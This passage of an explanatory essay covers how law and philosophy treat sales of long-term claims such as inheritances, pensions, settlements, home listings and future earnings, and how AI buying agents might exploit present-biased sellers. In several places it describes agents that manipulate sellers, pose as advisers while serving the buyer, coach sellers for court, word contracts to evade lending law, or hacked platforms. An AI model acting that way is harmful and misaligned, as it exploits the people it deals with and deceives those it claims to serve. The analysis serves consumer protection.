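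Researchers have begun to test whether a user's agent keeps acting in the user's interest under pressure. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) puts agents through 1,764 bargaining scenarios in which a scripted opponent may try to exploit them and the simulated user's instructions change. Users also need to know who is paying for the agent. The chatbot that sold sponsored books, for example, looked like an assistant helping people choose.

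Comparing offers is probably the more dependable service, because it doesn't require the agent to understand its user's psychology. If one buyer offers 100 for the claim and another offers 231, the agent only has to ask both to find the better price.

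## What happened when people sold long-term claims for cash, and how did the law respond?

People have sold long-term claims to human buyers for centuries, and courts have repeatedly had to decide whether to enforce the sales. The result often depends on whether a judge sees the deal as a sale or a loan, because many laws that protect borrowers do not cover sellers. Most of the rules from these disputes would also apply to an AI agent working for a firm, although some would be easy to avoid.

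### Heirs who raised money on an inheritance

In seventeenth-century England, young men from landed families often wanted money before they inherited. Saunders (2019), in *Corrupt Bargains and Unconscionable Practices*, studied 44 lawsuits over deals that such heirs and other spendthrifts made. Many heirs signed a post-obit bond, which required repayment only after a relative's death, and only if the heir was still alive. Lenders could double or triple their money. Because the lenders risked getting nothing, the bonds were exempt from the usury laws, which capped interest at 10 percent when the century began and 6 percent from 1660. Richard Berney, heir to one of the largest estates in Norfolk, made so many of these bargains that his debts used up the whole estate after he died in 1695.

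The Court of Chancery, which could override a contract on grounds of fairness, usually cancelled the bargain if the heir repaid what he had received with reasonable interest. This turned the deal into an ordinary loan. If a court did the same for someone who had sold a claim to 1,000 for 100, the seller would owe 432 after 30 years at 5 percent compound interest.

In the leading case, Chesterfield v Janssen (1751), the lender won. John Spencer, who was about 30, had borrowed £5,000 in 1738 and promised to pay £10,000 when his grandmother, the Duchess of Marlborough, died. She was about 80 and lived another six years, so the lender, Abraham Janssen, earned about 12 percent a year when the legal limit was 5. According to Parsons, in *The Law Of Contracts*, the judges would have set the bargain aside if Spencer had not confirmed it. He confirmed it after inheriting, by signing a new bond and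 paying part of the debt. By then, he could have cleared the debt with about a third of a year's income from the inheritance. The court made his executors pay the rest of the £10,000, with interest.

Courts also hesitated to judge a price by how things turned out. In Batty v Lloyd (1683), a woman sold the right to £700, due when two old women died, for about £350. Both old women died within two years and the seller regretted the sale, but the judge upheld it. He reasoned that the buyer would have had no remedy if they had lived another 20 years, and that "one that is necessitous must sell cheaper than those who are not".

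Later judges were stricter. Cases collected in McKendrick's *Contract Law* show that they came to require buyers of future inheritances to prove that they had paid a fair price, even when the seller was an experienced businessman. Parliament ended this requirement in 1867. The current version of its rule, section 174 of the Law of Property Act 1925 (*Acquisitions of reversions at an under value*), prevents courts from undoing an honest purchase merely because the price was low, but lets them set aside unconscionable bargains.

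Courts could still intervene in unfair deals after Parliament abolished the usury laws. In *Aylesford v Morris* (1873), a 22-year-old heir had borrowed about £7,000 at 60 percent a year, according to *The Great Money-Lending Case*, a newspaper report from the time. The court required the lender to prove that the deal was fair. He couldn't, so he got back only what he had lent, with 5 percent interest. In *Fry v Lane* (1888), a laundryman had sold his share of a future inheritance for £170 when an actuary valued it at £475. The court cancelled the sale because he was poor and uneducated, the price was far too low, and the only solicitor involved was also acting for the buyer.

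A firm whose AI agent made the same bargains could face the same test. The firm could keep a record of every conversation, which would help it meet the burden of proof. But these rules only work if someone sues. Heirs had estates worth suing over, whereas a person who has sold hundreds of tiny claims is unlikely to go to court over any of them. The rules may also discourage fair purchases, since a buyer who might have to defend the price decades later will offer less or refuse to buy.

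### Service members who took the lump sum

The best measurements of how people value such claims come from the US military, which cut its active force from about 1.9 million to 1.5 million in the early 1990s. It offered many people with 7 to 15 years of service a choice between a lump sum and an annuity if they left. The annuity paid 2.5 percent of their final annual basic pay for each year they had served, every year for twice as long as their service. The lump sum equalled six annual payments. According to Swain and Fairweather, English lenders in the past usually paid the same multiple for a life annuity, by coincidence.

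The examples in the table come from *Discount Rate Analysis for Blended Retirement System Lump Sum Payments* (Horowitz, Tate and Warner, 2017). The break-even rate is the discount rate at which the two options are worth the same before tax.

| Rank and service | Lump sum | Annuity per year | Years paid | Break-even rate | Took the lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlisted (E-5), 7 years | $16,655 | $2,776 | 14 | 17.5% | 95% |
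| Enlisted (E-7), 15 years | $51,216 | $8,536 | 30 | 19.8% | 74% |
| Officer (O-3), 7 years | $34,709 | $5,785 | 14 | 17.5% | 71% |
| Officer (O-4), 15 years | $94,114 | $15,686 | 30 | 19.8% | 30% |

Pleeter and Warner (2001), in *The Personal Discount Rate*, found that most of the more than 65,000 people who left the military chose the lump sum, which saved taxpayers $1.7 billion. They estimated personal discount rates ranging from zero to over 30 percent. Horowitz and his co-authors summarize the average differently in two passages. One gives more than 10 percent for officers and more than 30 percent for enlisted personnel, while the other gives 12 to 13 percent after inflation for the whole group. Inflation alone cannot explain the gap.

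Present bias is unlikely to be the main reason for these choices. Suppose an enlisted person in the second row has an ordinary discount rate of 7 percent and would spend the lump sum immediately. They would prefer the lump sum only if their beta were below about 0.41, but the average estimates described earlier are all above 0.65. A shortage of cash is a better explanation, because many people left suddenly during a recession. When service members later had to choose between a $30,000 bonus and a more generous pension, without leaving their jobs, their choices implied an average discount rate of only 5.7 percent after inflation.

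Congress used this research to price lump-sum pension payments. A law for the 2016 fiscal year created a pension scheme that lets military retirees exchange a quarter or half of the payments due before age 67 for a lump sum. The law required the Defense Department to calculate the lump sum from service members' average discount rates, so they get less if they are more impatient on average. The American Academy of Actuaries objected that the lump sum could be less than half of what a corporate pension plan would pay for the same benefit (Military Times, *The new military retirement system has major flaw, financial experts warn*, 2016).

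The department settled on an initial rate of 6.99 percent after inflation, while its pension fund expected to earn 2.5 percent. At these rates, someone who gives up 25 years of payments gets about 63 cents for every dollar the government would have to set aside to make them. An AI agent that estimated each customer's discount rate could do the same, but with a different price for each person and a secret method.

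### Injury victims who needed a judge's approval

People who win compensation for an injury in the United States often receive it as a structured settlement, which is paid over years or decades. This gives them a lasting income, but since the early 1990s companies have offered to buy the payments for cash. Gordon writes in *Enforcing and Reforming Structured Settlement Protection Acts* (2020) that these companies have bought billions of dollars' worth of payments, often at great profit, and left tens of thousands of victims and dependants without financial security. Congress and 49 states responded by requiring a court to approve each sale. The judge must find that the sale is in the victim's best interest.

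A company called Access Funding still bought settlements from people in Baltimore who had lead poisoning as children. The Public Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, says that companies in this business mostly approached people aged 18 to 26, and that Access Funding paid about 30 percent of what the settlements were worth. Maryland also required sellers to consult an independent adviser, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that Access Funding had sent them to a lawyer it paid. The CFPB sued in 2016, and a proposed order in 2021 required the company and two executives to give up $40,000. Victims received notices about compensation in November 2024, and CFPB payments have begun.

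A judge can miss a bad deal because the buyer and the seller both want it approved, and nobody else in the courtroom has a reason to argue against it. An AI agent could make this worse by preparing thousands of applications and coaching sellers on what to tell the judge. But whether a sale needs court approval depends on what the person is selling, so a buyer cannot avoid the requirement by using an agent.

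Extending court approval to every sale of a long-term claim would stop the trade in very small claims, because legal costs would exceed the buyer's profit. Hearings would also delay sensible sales, such as when someone needs money for an operation.

### Forty years for a few hundred dollars

MV Realty, a Florida company, paid homeowners a few hundred dollars for the exclusive right to act as their estate agent if they sold their home within 40 years. The Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford and Nevada Consumer Affairs Announce Settlement* says that owners who used another agent often owed 3 percent of the sale price, or $12,000 on a $400,000 house. The company filed the agreements in county property records. HousingWire reports that some agreements also bound the owner's heirs or charged a fee for refinancing.

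The deal pays the owner cash today but imposes a large penalty for a choice they may not make for decades. Present bias could make the cash more attractive, but an owner might also sign because they don't expect to move. They might also later forget that they signed.

Several states won cases against the company in 2026:

- In North Carolina, a court barred it from collecting its termination fees in January. In April, judgments that the company had agreed to cancelled more than 2,100 contracts and banned it from the state. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Wins MV Realty Case* (2026) puts restitution at $1.32 million, while Harrison (2026), in *MV Realty To Pay $4.5M To End NC Suit Over 40-Year Contracts*, gives the larger figure in the title for the settlement.
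- In California, a settlement voided all the contracts and barred the company and two executives from the real estate business for five years. The Real Deal's *MV Realty reaches settlement with California authorities* (2026) reports that they must also pay $2.5 million in restitution and penalties.
- Colorado announced a settlement in March that voids the contracts there, without any admission of wrongdoing.

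Some states also limited how long such agreements can last. Since 2023, Nevada has limited them to one year. According to the California Attorney General, California has limited exclusive listing agreements to two years since January 2024, and it also bans filing them in property records.

These limits would work well against AI agents, because a court only has to check the contract's length. An AI agent could offer a new contract every two years, but the owner could refuse each time. The limits also block few useful deals, since most owners need an estate agent for only a few months. A two-year limit on all long-term claims would be far more harmful, because it would rule out ordinary mortgages.

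Cancelling the contracts is also a more reliable remedy than banning the people who sold them. A ban would force an executive to find other work, but it wouldn't stop another company from using the same AI agent the next day.

### A tenth of a baseball player's earnings

In 2017 an investment company called Big League Advance paid Fernando Tatis Jr., an 18-year-old minor leaguer, $2 million for 10 percent of any future earnings in Major League Baseball. Four years later he signed a 14-year, $340 million contract with the San Diego Padres, which entitles the company to $34 million.

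This doesn't prove the price was unfair in 2017. A player who never reached the major leagues would have no such earnings to share, so Tatis sold part of his risk along with part of his income. Ignoring the delay, the company would break even if one in 17 players with the same deal later signed a contract this large. Someone with no savings might reasonably accept such an offer, and a rule against buying shares of future earnings would prevent that.

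Tatis stopped paying in 2024 and sued the company in California in June 2025, arguing that the deal was an illegal loan. An arbitrator ruled against him later that year. SanDiegoVille (2025) reports that the arbitrator found the money was an "unconditional advance" and not a loan, so California's lending laws did not apply. With interest and legal fees, the award came to $3.74 million, according to Front Office Sports' *Padres Star Fernando Tatis on Hook for Millions After Legal Setback*.

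Times of San Diego (2026) reports that at a hearing on 22 May 2026, Tatis's lawyers argued that the court should have considered whether the company was an unlicensed lender. Judge Judy Bae upheld the award, which covers only overdue payments and costs. Unless Tatis gets the agreement voided, he will also owe a tenth of his salary until his Padres contract ends in 2034.

Another court took a different approach to companies that advanced people cash while they waited for legal payouts. Hinshaw's *Court Comments on Distinctions in Litigation Funding Arrangements* explains that if the law did not let people transfer their payouts, they could not have sold them, so the advances were loans. A ban on selling a particular kind of claim can therefore bring a disguised loan back under lending law. An AI agent could propose whatever wording best avoids such rules, so courts have more reason to judge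 a deal by how it works rather than by what the contract calls it.

### Is a home equity contract a loan?

Home equity contracts have led to the same argument. CommonWealth Beacon's *Flexible financing or illegal reverse mortgage?* (2025) describes those offered by Hometap, a Boston company. A homeowner gets cash now and repays it, along with part of any increase in the home's value, when they sell, refinance or reach the end of the term.

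Suppose a company gives the owner of a $500,000 house $50,000 in cash, and the owner agrees to repay it later along with 40 percent of any increase in the house's value. If the house is worth $700,000 after ten years, the owner owes $130,000. If its value hasn't changed, the owner owes only $50,000, so the company shares some of the risk. But the full amount is due at once, and an owner who can't raise the money may have to sell the house.

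In August 2025 a federal appeals court found that a contract from another company, Unison, met the definition of a reverse mortgage under Washington State law. A reverse mortgage lets a homeowner borrow against the house and repay later, usually when they sell it. Unison had intended the contract to be an option to buy real estate (Financial Services Perspectives, 2025). The parties settled in October, but a lawyer quoted in Briefly's *Appeals court rules HEIs are reverse mortgages* says the opinion remains in place.

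Massachusetts is making a similar case against Hometap. The state does not allow reverse mortgages for people under 60, and its attorney general says Hometap's product is a reverse mortgage. RISMedia (2026) reports Hometap's defence that state officials raised no objections when it met them in 2018. A separate lawsuit reached federal court in July 2026. *Stevens v. Hometap Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company does not properly check whether owners will be able to pay, and gives them no financial counselling. Neither allegation has been proved.

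Maine has passed a law on home equity investment contracts. The National Consumer Law Center's *Home Equity Investment Loans Are Subprime Mortgages* (2026) urges other governments to regulate them as mortgages. Mortgage rules would bind the firm whether a person or an AI agent made the offer. But they could shut out people who own a valuable house but earn too little to qualify for a mortgage, including some retired people.

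### Limits on selling work, wages and pensions

The strictest limits apply to claims on a person's labour. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans involuntary servitude, and an 1867 law bans peonage, which means forcing someone to work off a debt. In Bailey v. Alabama (1911), a farm worker had signed up for a year's work, accepted a $15 advance and left after about a month. Alabama law treated leaving without repaying the advance as evidence of criminal fraud. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it used the threat of prison to make people work.

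Nobody can sign this protection away, so it would also apply to an AI agent's contract. It matters for present-biased people, who may keep putting off promised work until an enormous amount is due. They might still owe damages for leaving, but no court can make them do the work. However, the protection prevents people from firmly committing to a job, even when that commitment would persuade an employer to pay for years of training.

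California also bars employers from enforcing a personal services contract against a worker for more than seven years. In 1944 the actress Olivia de Havilland used this rule to leave Warner Bros., which had tried to extend her contract by the time she had spent suspended. The limit can discourage companies from investing in unknown performers, and California partly addressed this by letting record companies claim damages for albums an artist has not delivered.

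The seven-year rule covers a person's work but not a share of what they earn from it, so an AI agent could avoid the rule by buying a percentage of someone's income, as Big League Advance did. A seven-year limit on income shares would have ended the company's claim on Tatis's earnings in 2024, a decade before his Padres contract runs out. It would also have made that claim worth much less to the company in 2017, so he would have received less than $2 million.

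A wage assignment lets a lender collect directly from the borrower's employer. Since 1985, a Federal Trade Commission rule has barred most consumer lenders from taking assignments of future wages unless the borrower can cancel them at any time or they are part of a payroll deduction plan. A firm that lent through an AI agent would have to comply. But a firm buying a share of someone's earnings would say that it wasn't lending. An agent with permission to withdraw from the person's bank account could also collect on payday without involving the employer. The rule also removes a form of security that might have led lenders to charge some borrowers less.

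Pensions have stronger protection because federal law prevents people from signing away most private workplace pensions or their Social Security benefits before they receive them. If the 1,000 in the 30-year offer were due from such a pension, a buyer with a patient AI agent could not enforce the sale, whatever the contract was called. But the same rule stops someone with a terminal illness from selling payments they do not expect to live to collect.

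### When bankruptcy cancels the claim

Bankruptcy can free people from long-term claims that were legal when they agreed to them. In Local Loan Co. v. Hunt (1934), a man had borrowed $300 and assigned part of his future wages to the lender. After he went bankrupt, the lender tried to collect from his new wages. The Supreme Court did not allow it, because bankruptcy is supposed to give people a fresh start. American courts also refuse to enforce a promise not to use bankruptcy, so people would keep this protection even if an AI agent persuaded them to sign it away.

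Bankruptcy cancels a person's duty to pay, but a creditor with a valid claim on their house can usually still take the house. A buyer of future earnings might argue that it already owns part of them, so there is no debt to cancel, although the Hunt decision makes this harder to argue for wages not yet earned. Bankruptcy also makes credit more expensive, because lenders charge all borrowers for the losses they expect.

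Bankruptcy mostly helps people who cannot pay. It does little for someone who sold a claim too cheaply but has plenty of other money, as John Spencer had after he inherited.

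## When is a deal that both sides accept exploitative?

A person can sell a long-term claim cheaply without making a mistake, so a low price alone does not justify protecting them. The case for protection is stronger if they would have refused the same deal in advance, and stronger still if they accepted it because they wrongly predicted their own behaviour.

### Impatient, sophisticated and naive sellers

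A steadily impatient person who discounts at 12 percent a year values the 30-year claim at 33, so they gain 67 by selling it for 100. They would have made the same choice a year earlier. A ban on the sale would cost them the 67, and its only justification would be that other people are more patient.

The present-biased seller from the first section, with an ordinary discount rate of 7 percent and a beta of 0.7, also accepts the 100, but loses 31 when judged by their long-run preferences. If they are sophisticated about their bias, they might have paid in advance for a way to bind themselves. This is a good reason to offer people a voluntary lock on their pension or house. A ban is harder to defend, since the seller knows what they are doing and the ban would favour one of their conflicting preferences over the other.

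A naive seller turns down 100 in cash for a contract that pays 66 and lets them buy the claim back next year. Using that right would be worth 50 to them in today's money. They think they are 70 percent likely to save enough to use it, so they value the contract at 66 + 35 = 101. But they will probably keep putting off saving, so their true chance is 10 percent. The contract is worth 66 + 5 = 71, so they have given up 29.

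The naive seller has the strongest claim to protection, because they would have rejected the contract themselves if they had predicted their own behaviour correctly. They are also unlikely to use a voluntary lock, since they don't expect to need one. But regulators can misjudge people too. The experts whom Allcott and colleagues surveyed greatly overestimated how naive payday borrowers were.

A good protection should therefore prevent losses from misprediction while leaving impatient people free to sell. Preventing the sophisticated seller's loss of 31 is also a benefit, but only if long-run preferences are the right measure of welfare.

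### Which self counts?

Many economists judge welfare by people's long-run preferences because each person's plans are consistent when every option lies in the future. Present bias changes their choices only when an option is available today, and people often want help resisting it, as the payday borrowers in Indiana did.

Regret is a weaker argument, because in 30 years the impatient seller may also wish they had kept the 1,000, even though they never changed their mind about how much the future mattered.

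The economist Douglas Bernheim denies that the present self is simply mistaken. People planning ahead may underrate an experience they can appreciate only when they have it. Someone who decides in January to live frugally in June does not yet feel what they will be giving up.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a more cautious standard. Roughly, one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. An analyst may disregard a choice if there is separate evidence that the person misunderstood it. The sophisticated seller takes the 100 today but would have refused it a year ago, so neither selling nor refusing counts as better under this standard. The naive seller's choice rests on a false forecast, which is a reason to disregard the choice.

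In Gottlieb and Zhang's three-period example, the naive person loses even by the preferences they had when they signed. They valued the flexible contract at 1.22, which made it look as good as the plan without choices, but they would have valued it at only 0.96 if they had correctly predicted their own later choices. We can therefore object to this contract without deciding whether the long-run self should prevail.

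This still requires a correct forecast. Chatterjee and Garrett, whose model treats each customer as a single self, judge welfare by the firm's beliefs and assume that these are accurate. Their reason is that a firm meets many similar customers. A regulator could do something similar by requiring a buyer to provide records of how many past sellers bought their claims back.

### Can a deal be unfair if both sides gain?

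The impatient seller makes no mistake and gains 67, but the buyer might still be exploiting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains that most philosophers take exploitation to mean taking unfair advantage of someone, which can happen even when both sides gain. In a standard example, a trader charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off paying than dying of thirst, but the price still seems unfair.

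It is hard to say what makes the trader's deal with the hiker unfair. If fairness meant splitting the gains equally, the hiker would be exploiting the trader, because a life is worth far more than $1,000. The 30-year sale at 100 would also fail this test, because a patient buyer gets most of the gain.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed comparing a deal's price with what people would pay in a hypothetical competitive market, without undue pressure or unequal information. John Locke had used a similar standard in 1661. He thought a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in a town close to famine, if that was the going rate there, but that it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100. By Locke's standard, an agent acts unjustly if it offers someone less than the going rate because their rent is due today.

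Wertheimer's test is hard to apply without an established market. The fair price of the 30-year claim could be anywhere from about 100 to 412, depending on how patient we assume the competing buyers are. Pressure also does not always make a deal unfair. For example, someone who forgot their lunch has little reason to complain about paying the normal price for a sandwich.

Other philosophers look beyond the price. Hillel Steiner argues that exploitation requires an earlier injustice that weakened the victim's position, while Robert Goodin thinks we should protect vulnerable people whatever made them vulnerable. Benjamin Ferguson adds that an exploiter must believe, or ought to believe, that their gains wrong the other person. So if an AI agent learns by itself to find naive customers, a firm that never checks who pays its penalties could still be at fault, because it ought to have known.

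### Would forbidding the deal help?

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski has defended people who sell generators at inflated prices after a disaster. We don't usually blame those who stay at home and sell nothing, although they do less for the victims. His argument relies on the "non-worseness claim", which holds that if someone has a right not to deal with another person at all, a consensual deal that benefits both and harms nobody else cannot be worse than no deal.

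Wertheimer himself rejects this claim, as *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* notes. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Exploitation, Social Justice* suggests that accepting it may mean that neglecting vulnerable people is worse than we thought, rather than that exploitation is less bad.

Even if exploitation is wrong, a ban may hurt the people it is meant to protect. Jeremy Bentham made this argument against usury laws in 1787. With a ban, the impatient seller would lose 67 and might still need money for rent.

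A minimum price could work better than a ban, depending on the buyers. Suppose the only buyer discounts at 3 percent and the law sets a minimum of 231. The buyer still gains 181 by paying it, so the sale should go ahead, and the seller gets 131 more. But if every buyer needs a return of 8 percent, nobody will pay 231, and the seller keeps a claim worth 33 to them. A regulator needs to know whether the price is low because buyers face little competition or because their costs are high. The philosopher Allen Wood points out that governments can also give vulnerable people resources so they don't need to accept such offers.

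Zwolinski's defence is less persuasive when the seller is present-biased, because it assumes that both sides gain. The naive seller would have done better with the plain sale for 100, and the sophisticated seller is worse off by the standard of their long-run preferences.

*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that many deals philosophers call exploitative are not wrong, because people validly consent to them. This argument fits the impatient seller well. The naive seller also understands the contract's wording, but agrees because of a false belief about their own future behaviour, and it is much less clear whether that makes their consent invalid.

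### What the law asks

Courts and regulators ask how the two sides reached the deal, what its terms are, or both. They rarely ask whether a person is present-biased.

| Test | Bargaining process | Terms or outcome | Is plain present bias enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscionability (United States) | One side lacked a meaningful choice | Terms unreasonably favour the other side | No |
| Undue influence | Unfair pressure or abuse of trust | A bad deal may be evidence of it | No |
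| Abusive financial practices (United States) | Firm obstructs understanding, or takes unreasonable advantage of certain weaknesses | May help show that the advantage was unreasonable | No, but misprediction might be |
| EU AI Act, manipulation | AI system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Significant harm, actual or likely | No, unless the system exploits it |
| EU AI Act, vulnerability | AI system exploits age, disability, or a social or economic situation | Significant harm, actual or likely | No |

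**Unconscionability.** In Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture (1965), a store in Washington, D.C., sold goods on instalments to a woman it knew was supporting seven children on $218 a month. The contract spread her payments across all her purchases, so that she owned nothing until she had paid for everything. When she fell behind after buying a stereo, the store tried to take back goods she had bought as early as 1957. The appeals court ruled that judges could refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, and sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether this contract was unconscionable. American courts usually look for both a lack of meaningful choice and one-sided terms, though strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other.

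The 30-year offer would probably pass. The seller can refuse it, and an 8 percent return is lower than the interest on many consumer loans. But yearly rates can make a very low price look reasonable over such a long period. A buyer who paid 10 for the 1,000 would earn about 17 percent a year, which is less than many credit cards charge.

English courts have compared the price with an actuary's valuation instead. In *Fry v Lane*, the seller got 36 percent of the valuation, but the price alone did not decide the case. If an actuary discounted the 30-year claim at 5 percent, a price of 100 would be 43 percent of the valuation.

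In Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District (1966), a California teacher resigned after police arrested and questioned him. By his account, he had not slept for about 40 hours when two school officials came to his flat and told him to resign at once. The court allowed his claim of undue influence to proceed and listed signs of excessive pressure, including an unusual time or place, demands for an immediate decision, and no chance to consult an adviser. An AI agent that messages someone at midnight and insists on an answer before morning could show several of these signs.

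An agent could also abuse the user's trust by posing as their adviser while working for the buyer. A clearly labelled offer that the user can consider for a week has neither problem, even if present bias leads them to accept it.

A 2010 US law bars financial firms from abusive practices. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a product's terms, or if it takes unreasonable advantage of the consumer's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the firm.

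This could cover the naive seller if "lack of understanding" includes misunderstanding one's own future behaviour. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has taken both sides on this question. In 2017 it required payday lenders to check whether borrowers could repay, partly because it believed that many did not foresee how long they would stay in debt. In 2020, under new leadership, it revoked the requirement because it considered the evidence too weak and thought it enough for borrowers to understand the general risk without predicting their own case. On that view, a seller who knows that many people never buy back their claims understands enough.

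The CFPB also used this law against Access Funding, which bought settlements from lead-poisoning victims. It alleged that the company gave some people cash advances and then told them they had to complete the sale. Present bias could make such an advance hard to resist, but the CFPB objected to what the company told people afterwards. A buyer of 30-year claims might also argue that it isn't selling a financial product.

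### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU AI Act comes closest to addressing a counterparty that deliberately uses present bias. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the system also leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

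The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describe manipulative techniques as typically exploiting "cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities, or situational factors". In one example, a system secretly reads consumers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. An agent would be doing much the same if it secretly worked out when someone was most tempted by cash and made its offer then.

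The ban does not require intent, so it can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training. This matters because agents given only a sales target persuaded people about as well as agents given a list of tactics. But the European Commission does not consider manipulation a breach if it is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions.

Financial harm counts, and long-lasting or irreversible harm usually qualifies as significant. Selling a large part of a pension could meet this standard, but selling a single claim for the price of a coffee would not. Hundreds of such sales by one person might, because cumulative effects also count under the guidelines. EU consumer law does not require significant harm, so it may cover smaller losses. In the 2024 Compass Banca case, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair the decision-making of even an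 "average consumer", the usual benchmark in that law.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Present bias alone does not qualify, because anyone can have it. The guidelines exclude loneliness for a similar reason, although exploiting it may still count as manipulation. They include people in extreme poverty and, in some cases, those who are temporarily unemployed or have too much debt. One of their examples is an algorithm that aims ads for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are desperate for money. A fund that used AI to find people in serious debt and buy their pensions cheaply could therefore break this rule, even if it told them the truth.

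The bans still allow ordinary selling. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, and the guidelines call for reading the bans narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) says the guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice will have the final say.

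That may take years. The bans took effect in February 2025, but authorities could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most member states consulted saw no need to change the list of banned practices, but they had little practical experience with it.

The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act for systems offered by the company that made the underlying model, and for those built into very large online platforms (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). National authorities handle most other systems, which would include a buying agent that a fund built on another company's model. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research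 Service, 2026).

No authority appears to have penalised a firm under either ban for how its AI sells or lends. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covers a different kind of case. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the EU may investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms.

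## Does disclosure protect people?

Disclosure works best when people can act on what they learn. Notices about cost and repayment have reduced payday borrowing by more than a tenth, but similar notices to people who already had credit card debt barely changed how much they owed.

### What does a naive seller need to know?

A notice about the price only helps people who don't know the price. The naive seller in the previous section, who chose 66 and a buyback right over 100 in cash, knew both figures. Using the right would be worth 50 to them, but they thought they were 70 percent likely to use it when the true chance was 10 percent. Telling them that only one in ten people who signed this contract had bought their claim back would have been more useful. If the seller believed this applied to them, they would value the contract at 71 and take the 100.

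Even a notice that the seller only half believes might help. Suppose it lowers the seller's estimate from 70 to 50 percent. The buyer then has to pay 76 immediately instead of 66 to compete with the 100 in cash, which reduces the seller's loss from 29 to 19. But this assumes that the buyer can change only the cash payment. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's credit model, lenders can redesign the whole repayment schedule, and slightly naive borrowers lose as much as completely naive ones, so partly correcting borrowers' mistakes would achieve nothing.

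Disclosure does little for sophisticated sellers, who already predict their own behaviour correctly. Its advantage over a ban is that impatient people can still sell.

### Payday borrowers and the printed envelopes

Bertrand and Morse (2011) tested three kinds of notice in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*. In the summer of 2008, clerks at 77 stores of a national payday lender put borrowers' cash in envelopes printed with information. Bertrand and Morse randomly chose which envelope each store used each day, and a control group got the lender's usual envelope. About a fifth of the customers they asked, 1,441 people, agreed to take part. The lender's records showed how much these people borrowed over roughly the next four months.

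| Envelope | Information | Fall in chance of borrowing, per pay period | Fall in amount borrowed, per pay period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rates | 443% for a payday loan, compared with 16% for a credit card, 18% for a car loan and 10% for a subprime mortgage | 3.5 points | $38 |
| Cost in dollars | Borrowing $300 costs $45 for two weeks and $270 for three months, compared with $2.50 and $15 on a credit card | 5.9 points | $55 |
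| Other people's renewals | How many times people typically renew a payday loan before repaying it | 3.7 points | $28 |

The control group borrowed in 54 percent of pay periods, and the dollar envelope reduced the chance of borrowing by 11 percent relative to that rate. In the main estimates, the other two envelopes' effects on the chance of borrowing could be due to luck. However, the experiment was too small to show that the dollar envelope worked better than the others.

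Naivety was probably not the main problem for borrowers in the envelope experiment, which may explain why the envelope about other people's renewals did not work best. They had taken out nine loans on average in the previous year, so many probably knew how often they renewed. In Indiana, only the least experienced payday borrowers badly underestimated their future borrowing. Many people in the envelope experiment seem not to have added up the fees. Of the 185 participants Bertrand and Morse reached by phone, most of those who estimated the cost of borrowing $300 for three months gave the fee for a single pay period. Someone selling a 30-year claim for the first time lacks these borrowers' experience, so other people's records might help them more.

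The dollar envelope had a larger effect on people who described themselves as having more self-control. If these self-descriptions are a reasonable guide to present bias, it had the least effect on some of the people who most needed help. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) adds that the notices worked only for people whose loans were small relative to their income, perhaps because the others could not afford to stop borrowing.

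Borrowers received the envelope after they had agreed to the loan, so it could only affect their next decision. Disclosure at that point would be too late for someone selling a 30-year claim, who may never make a similar decision again.

### Texas turns the experiment into law

Since January 2012, Texas has required payday lenders to give customers a notice before every loan. It combines information from all three envelopes. One lender's copy of Texas OCCC's *Payday Loan* (2012), the form from the state's consumer credit regulator, showed that someone who borrowed $300 and repaid it in 12 instalments would pay back $885.82. Under the words "Of 10 people who take out a new payday loan", the form gave these figures:

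- 2½ repay on time in one payment
- 2 renew once or twice
- 1½ renew three or four times
- 4 renew five or more times.

*The effects of disclosure and enforcement on payday lending in Texas* (Wang and Burke, 2022) compared payday lending in Texas with lending in states that had not changed their rules, six months before and after Texas's disclosure law took effect. Lending in Texas fell by 13 percent relative to the other states. It fell by 17 percent among people paid monthly, who are more likely than others to stay in debt all year, and by 9 to 11 percent among people paid more often.

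Almost all of the reduction came from people taking out fewer loans. The average loan was only slightly smaller, and borrowers renewed and defaulted about as often as before. Lenders did not raise their prices. So the notice seems to have discouraged some people from borrowing without helping the rest repay sooner.

Austin and Dallas also limited payday loans to 20 percent of a borrower's monthly income, and required borrowers to repay at least a quarter of the original loan each time they renewed. Once the cities began enforcing these rules, lending fell by 61 percent in Austin and 44 percent in Dallas. But a larger fall in lending does not necessarily help borrowers more, because Allcott and colleagues' model suggests that most payday loans are worth having.

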